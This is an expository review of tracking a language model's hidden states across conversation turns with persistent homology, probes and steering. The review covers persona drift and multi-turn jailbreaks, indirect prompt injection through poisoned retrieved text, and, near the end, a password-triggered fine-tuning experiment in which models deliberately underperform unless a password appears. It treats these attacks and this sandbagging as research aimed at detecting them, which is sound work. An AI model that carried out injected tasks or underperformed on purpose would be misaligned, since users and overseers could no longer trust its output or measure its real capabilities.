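# Tracking a Language Model's Internal State Across Conversation Turns with Topological Data Analysis

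## What a model's internal state is and how it can change over a conversation

A large language model writes text piece by piece, and for each piece it computes long lists of numbers. These numbers, which the user never sees, are the model's internal state. They change over a conversation, for example when the model shifts the character it plays or when a user works gradually towards an answer the model should refuse. Researchers mostly track these changes with simple tools, such as a weighted sum of the numbers or a distance between two lists. Topological data analysis (TDA) is a family of methods that describe the shape of a set of points by its clusters, loops and cavities at many scales. The question is whether TDA reveals structure in a conversation's internal states that the simpler tools miss. As of December 2026, the evidence is indirect. Researchers have applied topology to language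 models across prompts, layers, training checkpoints and reasoning steps, but no published study appears to have followed internal states across the turns of a dialogue.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions. For the token at position i, layer l computes

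x(i, l) = x(i, l − 1) + attention + feedforward.

The attention term brings in information from position i and every earlier position, with weights that depend on the tokens involved. The feedforward term works on position i alone. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the vector is a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. A hidden state, or activation, is the total for one token at one layer.

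*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, so each token yields 32 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The individual coordinates mean little because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Such a rotation also preserves the distances and angles between states, which probes, ordinary geometry and topology all depend on.

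A model receives a chat as one long text, in which software has joined the messages so far and marked where each speaker begins and ends. The model then continues that text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its test prompts this way, adding each new question to the end of the whole conversation. Attention uses no later tokens, so the state of a token in the tenth exchange can depend on all nine before it, but nothing in the tenth can alter the states already computed for the first. "The internal state changes" is therefore shorthand for a difference between the states the model computes for new tokens and those it computed for earlier ones. Part of that difference usually arises just because the new tokens spell different words.

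### From a conversation to a set of points

Lampinen and colleagues count a user message and the model's reply together as one turn, and call the empty prompt before the first message turn 0. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) counts each message as a turn, so its 28-turn conversations, with 14 messages from each side, would have 14 turns by Lampinen and colleagues' count.

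Researchers who record a model's internal state during a conversation have to choose which layers to read. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, use one layer per model, layer 22 for Qwen3-14B and layer 16 for Llama-3.1-8B. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, read eight layers across the model's depth and could tell harmful conversations from benign ones best in the middle-to-late layers. Failing to find something at one layer is therefore only weak evidence that it is absent from the others.

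The choice of token matters as much. Liang and colleagues take the last token of each user message, which gives one state per turn, just before the model answers. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, also use the last token by default, in a filter that guards private data. The last token is the natural choice because only its state can draw on everything up to that point. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead average the states over all the tokens of each reply, which describes how the model is speaking rather than what it has just read. Husieva and Alvarez read two neighbouring tokens, the end of the user's message and the marker that closes it. They chose these because Zhao and colleagues had found, on single prompts, that states at the end of the message group by whether the request is harmful, while states at the marker group by whether the model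 refuses.

Each of these choices has a drawback. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), a topological study of models during training, pooling over tokens removed most of the difference between training objectives, because the difference was at a single token. Reading only the last token can miss information held at earlier positions. *Lost with a Map* (2026) distinguishes the final position before the model's output from the positions where facts entered the dialogue, and notes that an outdated fact may remain represented where it entered. For example, if a user moves a booking from Friday to Saturday, the states of the earlier message may still represent "Friday".

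In a conversation of 15 turns with 300-token replies, averaging one layer's states over each reply gives 15 points, while keeping the state at every reply token gives 4,500. Fifteen points have only 105 distances between them, which leaves little shape to find, and a cluster or loop could easily be an accident. The 4,500 points have about ten million distances and plenty of shape, but neighbouring tokens are not independent samples, and grammar and wording will produce much of that shape whether or not the model's character has changed. Another option is to pool conversations. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subject areas and averaged the states at each turn number. Without that averaging, the same data would give up to 100 points for every turn.

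A trajectory is the ordered sequence of states, or points, that a conversation produces at a chosen layer, with one or more per turn. An activation cloud is the same set of points without their order. Reversing the order of the 15 points reverses the trajectory but leaves the cloud unchanged. Persistent homology, the main TDA method, records the scales at which clusters and loops appear and disappear. Its standard form takes a cloud as input, so it does not use the order of the points.

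### Reading a state and changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off a hidden state. A researcher collects states with labels, for example from harmful and harmless requests, and fits one weight for each coordinate. The score of a new state h is a weighted sum,

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

where d is the number of coordinates and b a constant. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) passes such a sum through a function that squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. Das and Fioretto simply flag a message when the score crosses a threshold. The idea goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced probes as a way to look at a network's layers one at a time.

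A steering vector changes the state instead of reading it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives a standard recipe. For each of many prompts, take one response that shows some behaviour and one that does not, record the hidden states for both, and average the differences. The result is a vector v. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces each state at that layer:

h ← h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, as did the one in the earlier *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023).

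Suppose a two-dimensional state is h = (3, 1), and a probe has weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0. The probe's score is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. Steering with v = (1, 0) and α = −2 moves the state to (1, 1) and lowers the score to 1. Moving the original state by (1, 2), a slightly longer step, takes it to (4, 3), where the score is still 2·4 − 1·3 = 5. The score stays the same because the step is at right angles to the probe's weights. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a state can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. Much of the case for topology depends on whether anything important happens in those directions.

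### Persona drift and multi-turn jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant. Persona drift is a gradual move away from that default character during a conversation. Lu and colleagues use the term for models that slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour, but many cases are less dramatic. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models about their favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model typically answers "I don't have preferences", but after a long coding session the same model may answer Python and give a reason. They asked 23 models similar questions at several points in a real coding session, and compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. Of the 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like manner.

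The loss was often already present at the earliest point measured, so the drift in these data looks less gradual than the term usually implies. Ding and colleagues also define drift by behaviour alone and do not assume that any persona inside the model has changed. A shift in what a model writes is a reason to look for a shift in its hidden states, but not a substitute for measuring one.

Coding looks much safer in simulations by Lu and colleagues. Their models stayed near their default character during coding and writing help, but moved away from it in therapy-like talk and philosophical discussions about AI. The two results need not conflict, because the studies used different models and conversations of very different lengths. The simulated chats stopped at 15 turns, while the coding session ran to 1,242. One team also measured hidden states, while the other scored replies.

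Some papers use "persona drift" for nearly the reverse, a model's return from an assigned character to its default one. Leins and colleagues told models to play a student with ADHD and measured how the symptoms faded from the student's side of the conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) likewise found that phrases typical of an assigned character become less common over a dialogue, while those of the model's ordinary voice return. A measurement that detects one kind of drift could easily have the wrong sign for the other.

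A multi-turn jailbreak is an attempt to obtain a forbidden answer through a series of messages instead of one. Each message can look harmless by itself because the harm emerges only from the accumulated context, so a filter that checks messages one at a time can miss it. Husieva and Alvarez tested how much of this context the hidden states retain. They generated attacks on three open models and fed each model either the whole conversation or the latest message alone. Harmful and benign conversations were consistently easier to tell apart with the full history. Putting the same history into a single long message generally made them harder to tell apart, so the division into turns itself seems to affect the hidden states.

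Unlike a jailbreak, drift doesn't require an attacker. Lu and colleagues describe conversations that went wrong simply because of their subject.

### What moves along a trajectory

Papers use the word "trajectory" for several different things, and a result about one doesn't carry over to the others. Liang and colleagues use it for hidden states across turns, with one state per user message, taken at a fixed layer. Four other papers study changes that can happen within a single turn. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) uses the word for the path that states take from layer to layer in one pass through the model, before it produces a new token. *HalluZig* (2026), a topological method for detecting made-up answers, follows features along the same path. *TrajGuard* (2026) follows a path token by token through one reply. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models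 via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) applies topology to the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, follow whole conversations, but they track text embeddings rather than hidden states. They had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and used SBERT, a separate model that maps text to vectors, to turn each written reply into a text embedding of 384 numbers. Text embeddings are easy to mistake for activations because authors use the term "latent space" for both. An activation comes from inside the model that is holding the conversation and can depend on everything in its context, while a text embedding of a reply depends only on the words of that reply. If a model writes "Yes, of course" in turn 2 and again in turn 12, the two embeddings are identical, but the hidden states generally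 differ.

Researchers can compute embeddings without access to a model's internals, so Ko and Geiping could include closed models such as Claude and GPT. Lu and colleagues embedded the user's messages with a separate model and found that a message's embedding predicted rather well where the hidden states of the next reply would lie between those of the default assistant and those of other characters. A cluster or loop in an activation cloud may therefore reflect little more than a change of subject visible in the transcript.

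There are three main views on how best to track a model's internal state over a conversation. The first is that topology is worth the considerable computation it takes, because clusters and loops in an activation cloud can form or dissolve while a probe's score stays the same. The second is that a few well-chosen directions are enough, and that they can also be used to correct the model. One such direction is the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant. The third is to keep the whole hidden state but measure only its ordinary geometry: how far the state moves at each turn, how sharply it changes direction and how widely the states spread.

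## How persistent homology describes a set of activations, and what it leaves out

Persistent homology turns the distances between hidden states into a barcode, with one bar for each cluster or loop. For a short conversation, the calculation is small enough to do by hand. It discards some information about the hidden states, which limits what a barcode can show about drift.

### From distances to a barcode

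The first step is to compute the distance between every pair of points. For two hidden states x and y with d coordinates, the usual choice is the Euclidean distance,

dist(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²).

A set of n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise distances, and the rest of the method uses only these distances. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, give their software a table of distances as input.

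Next, we choose a scale ε and draw an edge between any two points at most ε apart. Where three points are all joined to one another, we fill in the triangle between them. Where four are, we fill in the tetrahedron, and larger groups give its higher-dimensional counterparts. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε. Bauer (2019), in *Ripser*, defines it more compactly as the collection of all non-empty sets of points whose largest pairwise distance is at most ε.

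The data don't determine which ε is right, so persistent homology increases ε from zero and tracks how the complex changes. As ε grows, the complex gains edges and triangles but never loses any, so each complex contains all the earlier ones. This sequence of complexes is the Vietoris–Rips filtration.

At ε = 0, every distinct point is its own cluster. When an edge joins two clusters, one of them ends. A loop appears when an edge closes a ring of points with a hole in it, and disappears once triangles cover the hole. Each feature contributes one bar, which runs from the scale at which the feature appears (its birth) to the scale at which it disappears (its death). Together, the bars form the barcode. H0 contains the bars for clusters, H1 those for loops, and H2 those for cavities, though studies of language models often stop at H1.

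Every H0 bar starts at zero. A cloud of n points has n − 1 finite H0 bars and one that never ends, because all the points form a single cluster at a large enough scale.

Persistent homology finds loops using linear algebra. *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* (2017) defines the number of loops as one dimension minus another. The first is the number of independent closed paths along the edges, which equals the number of edges minus the number of points plus the number of clusters. The second is the number of those paths that triangles fill in.

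### An octagon and a line

Suppose a conversation has eight turns with one hidden state per turn, and the states lie at the corners of a regular octagon of radius 1. Real states would not be this regular, but the example can be checked by hand. The distance between two corners is 0.765 if they are neighbours, 1.414 if they are two steps apart, 1.848 if they are three steps apart, and 2 if they are opposite. The complex therefore changes at only these four scales.

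| Scale ε | Edges | Triangles | Clusters | Closed paths | Filled in | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.765 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.765 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.414 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 1.848 | 24 | 32 | 1 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 56 | 1 | 21 | 21 | 0 |

At 0.765, all eight sides appear. Seven of them merge the eight clusters into one, and the eighth closes the loop. At 1.414, triangles fill in the rim but leave the middle open. At 1.848, some triangles are large enough to contain the centre, and they fill the loop. The barcode has seven finite H0 bars from 0 to 0.765 and one H1 bar from 0.765 to 1.848.

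These numbers depend on conventions. The definition in *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* joins points up to 2ε apart, which halves every value, so the octagon's loop would last from 0.383 to 0.924. The Čech complex, an alternative that takes more computation, fills a triangle only when balls around its three corners share a point. With this complex, the loop would last until 2 on the table's scale.

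If the eight states instead lie on a straight line with a spacing of 0.765, seven H0 bars again end at 0.765, but no ring closes, so H1 is empty. H0 is therefore the same for a conversation whose states circle back and one whose states move steadily away, while H1 differs. If the turns follow the octagon in order, the distance between the first and last states is a much simpler way to tell the two apart. It is 0.765 on the octagon and 5.36 on the line.

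H0 is more useful for an abrupt change. If four states lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a line and the other four at 2.3, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, as if the model had switched from one character to another, six H0 bars end at 0.1 and one lasts until 2. The long bar indicates two separate groups, but finding them hardly requires topology. Damrich and colleagues point out that computing H0 is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a standard method that keeps merging the two nearest clusters. Bauer computes H0 from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points, and the finite H0 bars have the same lengths as its edges. Anything that clustering and ordinary distances miss would have to be in H1 or higher.

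### Comparing and summarising barcodes

Two barcodes can have different numbers of bars, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. The Wasserstein distance instead pairs up their bars as cheaply as possible. One common rule sets the cost of a pair at the difference between the two births or between the two deaths, whichever is larger. A bar without a partner costs half its length, the price of shrinking it to nothing. The distance of order p is then

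W_p = (cost₁^p + cost₂^p + …)^(1/p)

for the cheapest pairing. Between the octagon and the line, the H0 distance is zero and the H1 distance is 0.54, half the length of the octagon's single loop. The closely related bottleneck distance uses only the largest cost in the best pairing. If a hundred bars each grow by 0.01, the bottleneck distance is 0.01, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 for order 2 and 1 for order 1. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large Wasserstein distance without any single feature having changed much.

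Most classifiers need a fixed number of inputs, so researchers often reduce a barcode to summary statistics. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, use 41 of them. Thirty-five are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of five quantities: H0 deaths, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of H1 bars. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their persistence entropy, each computed separately for H0 and H1. After removing statistics that correlated strongly with one already kept, Fay and colleagues had between four and nine left at each layer of the model Mistral 7B.

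The mean H0 death is the average edge length in the minimum spanning tree, so it measures how far apart neighbouring states lie. It is 0.765 for the octagon and 0.37 for the two groups of four. When a study reports a topological difference based on mean H0 death, one cloud may only be more spread out than the other.

Persistence entropy measures how evenly the total length is shared among the bars. If bar i has length ℓᵢ, its share is pᵢ = ℓᵢ / (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + …), and

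E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Seven bars of equal length have a persistent entropy of ln 7, about 1.95, the maximum for seven bars. The two groups of four have a persistent entropy of 0.95, because one bar accounts for most of the total length. Doubling every distance changes neither value.

A loop count or an entropy value means little without the same measurement on noise, because high entropy is easy to mistake for rich structure. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* includes a control made of pure Gaussian noise, which produced about 238 loops and an H0 entropy of about 5.07. That entropy is practically the maximum possible, since the study's samples of 160 points give 159 finite H0 bars and ln 159 is about 5.07.

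### Stability, and noise in many dimensions

Persistent homology is appealing largely because a small change in the data produces only a small change in the barcode, a result known as the stability theorem. If no state moves by more than δ, no distance between states changes by more than 2δ. The old and new bars of the Vietoris–Rips filtration can then be paired so that no birth or death shifts by more than 2δ, and only bars of length 4δ or less can appear or vanish. The bar for the octagon's loop has length 1.08, so the loop is certain to survive if every state moves by less than 0.27.

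The theorem implies that similar clouds have similar barcodes, but very different clouds can have similar barcodes too. For example, bending the line of eight states into a right angle does not change its barcode.

The guarantee also weakens as the number of dimensions grows. Random noise of size σ in each of d coordinates moves a state by about σ√d. In 4,096 dimensions, keeping that movement below 0.27 requires σ below about 0.004, which is less than half a percent of the octagon's radius.

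Damrich and colleagues show what can happen outside the guarantee. They sampled points from a circle of radius 1 and added noise of size σ = 0.25 to every coordinate. In two dimensions, the noise pushes some points towards the middle, and the loop fills in early. In d = 50 dimensions, the noise instead makes all the distances similar. Two points that started from the same place on the circle end up about σ√(2d) = 2.5 apart, and points from opposite sides end up about 3.2 apart. The true loop is then hard to distinguish from accidental ones.

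*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. When the number of points is fixed and the dimension d grows, the error in H0 grows like √d, while the H1 bars move to ever larger scales without their lengths growing to match. A single conversation with one state per turn also has fewer points than dimensions. It might have 15 points in 4,096 dimensions. The proof assumes independent noise of equal strength in every coordinate. Variation between hidden states, much of which comes from wording and subject, probably doesn't fit that assumption, so how badly the problem affects language models has to be measured.

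One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the few directions in which the points vary most. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that a normalised form of PCA keeps the error from growing without limit as the dimension rises, though it does not remove it. Damrich and colleagues object that the method requires knowing the true number of dimensions in advance, and found that it did worse than their own approach, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and counts two points as close when many short routes connect them. With these distances, they recovered the circle's loop in 50 dimensions. But a 15-turn conversation with one state per turn has barely enough points for nearest neighbours to be meaningful.

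Reducing dimensions can also create or destroy loops. An octagon seen edge-on is a line segment, so its loop is lost. A spiral staircase has no loop, but it looks like a circle from above. A conversation's activations could form a similar spiral if they drifted slowly in one direction while the conversation kept cycling through the same subjects. If the drift were small compared with the changes of subject, PCA would drop it, and the barcode would show a loop even though the activations never returned to their starting point.

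### Cost and subsampling

The amount of computation needed for H1 depends mainly on the number of triangles. A set of n points has up to n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 of them, so doubling the points multiplies the triangles by about eight. Fifteen turn states have up to 455 triangles, while 4,500 reply tokens from the same conversation have up to about 15 billion. There are up to 2ⁿ − 1 groups of all sizes among n points, which is why researchers rarely go far beyond H1. Computing a barcode is therefore practical with one state per turn, but becomes difficult when a study keeps every token or pools many conversations.

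Good software greatly reduces the time and memory needed. Ripser, the program Bauer describes, recomputes most of the large matrix involved whenever it needs it, instead of storing it. Nearly all features are born and die at the same scale, and Ripser skips most of these. In one test set of 2,000 points, only 576 of about 1.39 million potential H1 bars had any length. Ripser processed this set in 2.4 seconds on a desktop computer, using less than 100 megabytes of memory. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) describes Ripser++, a version for graphics processors.

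Even with Ripser++, Fay and colleagues could not compute a barcode for their full dataset of more than 62,000 examples. For each layer and each of two conditions, they instead drew 64 random subsamples of 4,096 points and computed a barcode for each subsample. Much smaller subsamples were often enough to distinguish the conditions. In the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B, a classifier separated the two conditions perfectly with 30 subsamples of 100 points per condition, although the first layer needed at least 500 subsamples.

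Subsamples of the same point cloud overlap, so they aren't independent observations. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* reports that treating them as independent greatly exaggerated the statistical significance of its results. Each barcode describes a whole subsample, and a single hidden state has no finite bars. A perfect score therefore means that the classifier can label a batch of a hundred or more prompts, which is much easier than labelling one.

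### Order, direction and position

A barcode doesn't depend on the order of the turns, so very different conversations can share one. If the octagon's states come in a different order, with each turn jumping three corners ahead, the path through the eight states grows from 5.36 to 12.93 but the barcode stays the same. The two groups of four show why this matters for persona drift. Suppose one group lies near the default assistant and the other near another character. The barcode is the same whether the model drifts (four turns near the assistant, then four near the character), recovers (the reverse), or wavers throughout (turns alternating between the groups).

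Moving or rotating the whole cloud doesn't change the barcode, because every distance stays the same. For example, steering adds the same vector αv to every state at a layer, so that layer's barcode does not change, however much the model's behaviour does. The score of a linear probe with weights w would change by α(w·v). Similarly, if drift moved all the states of a reply by an equal amount along the Assistant Axis, their barcode would not change.

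This insensitivity to position is useful for other purposes, and Fay and colleagues value it because it lets them compare models with unrelated coordinates. Scale does affect the result, since doubling every distance doubles the birth and death values of every bar. In their data for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average birth of a loop differed between conditions by 0.0005 at the first layer and by more than 18 at the last. Comparisons between layers therefore need a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as entropy or the ratio of birth to death.

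A barcode can also fail to show a return to the starting point. Suppose the states at seven turns lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, so the conversation moves away for three turns and then retraces its steps exactly. The finite H0 bars are three of length 1 and three of length zero, and there is no loop. Bauer's definition excludes bars of length zero, so the barcode is the same as that of the one-way path 0, 1, 2, 3. Measuring each state's distance from the first does show the return.

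A return path close to the outward one produces only short H1 bars. If the two paths run parallel at a distance of 0.1, two loops appear, each with a bar only 0.005 long. A long H1 bar requires the distance between the paths to be large compared with the steps along them, as it is on the octagon. Even a long bar doesn't prove that the conversation moved around the loop, because the same eight states would produce the same bar in any order.

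A barcode is evidence of change only when combined with information from outside it. One source of that information is a labelled comparison, in which the researcher computes barcodes for two sets of states that differ in a known way and checks whether the shapes of the two clouds differ too. Fay and colleagues do this with clean prompts and "poisoned" ones, which contain an attacker's instructions hidden in a retrieved text. A version for dialogue might take a hundred conversations and compare their states at turn 2 with their states at turn 12, or compare conversations that drifted with ones that didn't, at the same turn.

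The other option is to build the order into the analysis. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* computes one barcode per training checkpoint and then the Wasserstein distance between each barcode and the next. It also shuffles the checkpoints and repeats the calculation to check that the order matters. Zigzag persistence follows individual features from one cloud to the next, and sliding windows give a barcode for each short run of consecutive turns.

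Knowing the order of the turns still doesn't show whether the model is drifting or recovering. The Wasserstein distance between two barcodes is the same in both directions, so a recovery that exactly reversed a drift would give the same distances in reverse order. Adding the turn number to each state as an extra coordinate doesn't solve this. Shuffling the turns would then change the barcode, but reversing them would only mirror the cloud, which leaves every distance, and so the barcode, the same. To tell drift from recovery, a researcher has to choose a reference point, such as the states of the default assistant, and measure how far each turn is from it.

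## The case that topology shows what linear methods miss

A barcode describes how hidden states are arranged relative to one another, but not their order or position. Supporters of topology argue that this relative arrangement matters because some of what a model represents can't be captured by a single direction, and because a probe is applied to each state separately. Their main evidence comes from experiments on models under attack, which used single prompts rather than conversations.

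### Features that are not single directions

The best-known example is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days around a circle in calendar order. The months form a similar circle in both models, and the years of the twentieth century form one in GPT-2.

A single linear probe can't recover the order of the days around a circle. Suppose the days sit at equal angles on a circle of radius 1 and the probe's weights point at Monday. Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, and Wednesday and Saturday both score −0.22. Other weights can give all seven days different scores, but none put them in calendar order, because the scores rise along one side of the circle and fall along the other.

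Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into simpler parts a and b that either are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never occur together. Their examples are the latitude and longitude of a place, which are independent, and breeds of dog, which are mutually exclusive. A circle is not reducible. If its radius is 1, then a² + b² = 1 whichever way the axes point, so knowing a leaves at most two possible values for b.

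They also tested whether models use the circles. They asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, then moved the model's state to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a shape in the hidden states doesn't guarantee that the model can calculate with it.

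The weekday circle is weaker support for topology than it first seems. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles are still linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space. Two linear probes at right angles give a day's exact position, and their "circular probe" is such a pair of weighted sums. The circle therefore shows that one direction can be too few, but it doesn't show that linear methods fail.

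It is also unclear how much of the circle the model uses. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a given day moved the state towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next, as if positions between days stood for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. When they steered a model around the circle at constant speed from an early layer, its behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Clock times moved a state by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing a state along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. In ordinary web text, the states formed seven clusters with nothing between them.

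A barcode would show only part of this. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 produce an H1 bar from 0.87 to 1.95, and a densely filled circle produces one from about 0 to 1.73, so both have a long-lived loop. The H0 bars would show the gaps between the days, but only an intervention like steering can test whether positions in the gaps mean anything. Gupta and colleagues also found that a change of context shifted all seven days together without rotating them around the circle, which would hardly change their barcode.

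The better argument for topology is that it needs no labels. Engels and colleagues had to know which day each state represented before they could fit their probes, but persistent homology can find a loop that nobody has identified beforehand. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) and *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) both report that it finds loops in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where researchers already expect a circle.

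Finding unknown loops in a language model has proved harder. Engels and colleagues searched with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions into 1,000 clusters and tested each cluster for irreducibility. The three circles in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, but few other high-ranking clusters had a clear meaning. In a blog post, *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, the author tried to improve on this by scoring each cluster on how far its longest loop stands out from the rest, but called the results underwhelming. The search missed even the weekday circle, and one high-scoring cluster was mostly fragments from the beginnings of texts, many starting with "E".

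The post plausibly attributes this to a small sample of text and an off-the-shelf autoencoder. It also lists clusters that were significant at the 5 percent level, but it set that threshold using the clusters' own scores, so about one in twenty would pass even if none contained a real loop.

### Relations among states

A linear probe scores each hidden state separately, so it can miss differences in how a group of states is arranged. Suppose eight states lie at the corners of an octagon and another eight lie very close to its centre. Every linear probe gives the two groups nearly the same average score, and the octagon's scores fall on both sides of the central group's, so no single threshold separates them. Barcodes distinguish the groups because only the octagon has long bars. But each state's distance from the centre also distinguishes them, so the example supports looking beyond linear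 probes but doesn't favour topology in particular.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, study relations within a single question. They treat the states of all its tokens at one layer as an activation cloud and reduce the cloud's barcode to seven numbers, three from H0 and four from H1. They use these numbers to recognise ill-posed questions, which have either no valid answer or more than one. Across eight models, their method's average F1 score, a measure of classification quality, was 78.6 percent on a yes-or-no test, compared with 75.5 percent for the strongest baselines. With nine classes, it was 39.4 percent, compared with 36.6 percent.

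These gains are modest. Jiang and colleagues also prove that two of their numbers can separate ambiguous questions from well-posed ones, but the proof assumes that ambiguous questions produce more scattered or more loop-like point clouds, and that assumption needs evidence. Still, one question has enough tokens to compute a barcode, and one turn of a conversation would too.

Barcodes also allow comparisons between models. A probe fitted to Llama does not work on Qwen, and Fay and colleagues note the same limitation in sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries depend on the weights of one model. With barcodes, a researcher could test whether persona drift changes the shape of both models' activation clouds in the same way, without first finding matching directions. The comparison works best for the sign of a change, because the typical distance between states differs between models.

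### The shape of prompts under attack

The largest body of evidence comes from Fay and colleagues, who asked whether quite different attacks change a model's hidden states in the same way. The first attack they studied was indirect prompt injection. Each example combines a user's request with a block of retrieved text, and in the poisoned version that text contains a second, hidden task. They recorded the last token's state at five layers in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each point in a cloud therefore represents a different prompt, and the barcode describes how thousands of prompts lie relative to one another.

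For each subsample of prompts, they reduced the barcode to their 41 summary statistics and compared clean prompts with poisoned ones. The poisoned prompts repeatedly produced H0 bars that ended later and fewer but longer-lasting loops.

| Model | Later H0 deaths | Fewer loops | Longer-lived loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | yes | yes, but reversed at layer 32 | yes |
| Mistral 7B | yes | yes | yes |
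| Llama 3 8B | yes | yes | yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | yes | yes | yes, but reversed at layer 32 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama 3 70B | yes | no consistent direction | yes |

Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression". The number of features shrinks, but neighbouring points lie further apart, which is why H0 deaths come later. A clean cloud has many small loops of similar length, while a poisoned one has fewer loops, which form at larger scales.

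Of the three differences, the drop in the number of loops is the best evidence that the cloud changed shape. If an attack simply stretched the whole cloud, every H0 bar would end later and every loop would last longer, but the number of loops would stay the same. At the last layer of Mistral 7B, the average loop formed 14.7 units later under attack and lasted only 0.3 units longer, but there were also about 166 fewer loops, which stretching can't explain. However, the loop count is also the measure that reverses in the last layer of Phi-3-mini and shows no trend in the largest model.

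In contrast, mean H0 death was the statistic that best distinguished the two conditions. Fay and colleagues caution against concluding that loops are unimportant, because the H0 and H1 statistics were strongly correlated and one had to represent the others. But if H0 contains most of the same information as H1, much of the signature may reflect ordinary distances between points.

A classifier using only the barcode summaries separated clean from poisoned batches perfectly in all six models, but Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear classifiers also separate individual prompts with high accuracy. They mainly claim that barcodes help explain the differences a probe can detect, by describing how the arrangement of the two sets of states differs.

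Only the poisoned prompts contain a hidden task, so the barcodes alone can't show whether the change of shape reflects a compromised model or just a more complicated prompt. Fay and colleagues partly address this with a simpler measure. For each example, they took the change in the model's state after it read the retrieved text, found the 30 most similar changes, and compared the variation along their main direction with the variation along all other directions. In the middle layers, the variation was spread over more directions than in clean prompts when the model carried out or ignored the hidden task, and over fewer when it refused. The local geometry therefore depends on how the model responds to an attack, but the results were similar whether it carried out the hidden task or ignored it. The measure also uses PCA rather than topology.

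The second attack takes place during training. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions. Each question appeared once with a password and the right answer, and once with no password and a wrong answer. The models learned to underperform unless the prompt contained the password. In Llama 3, the underperforming state had fewer loops at all five layers, and they formed later, as in the prompt-injection data.

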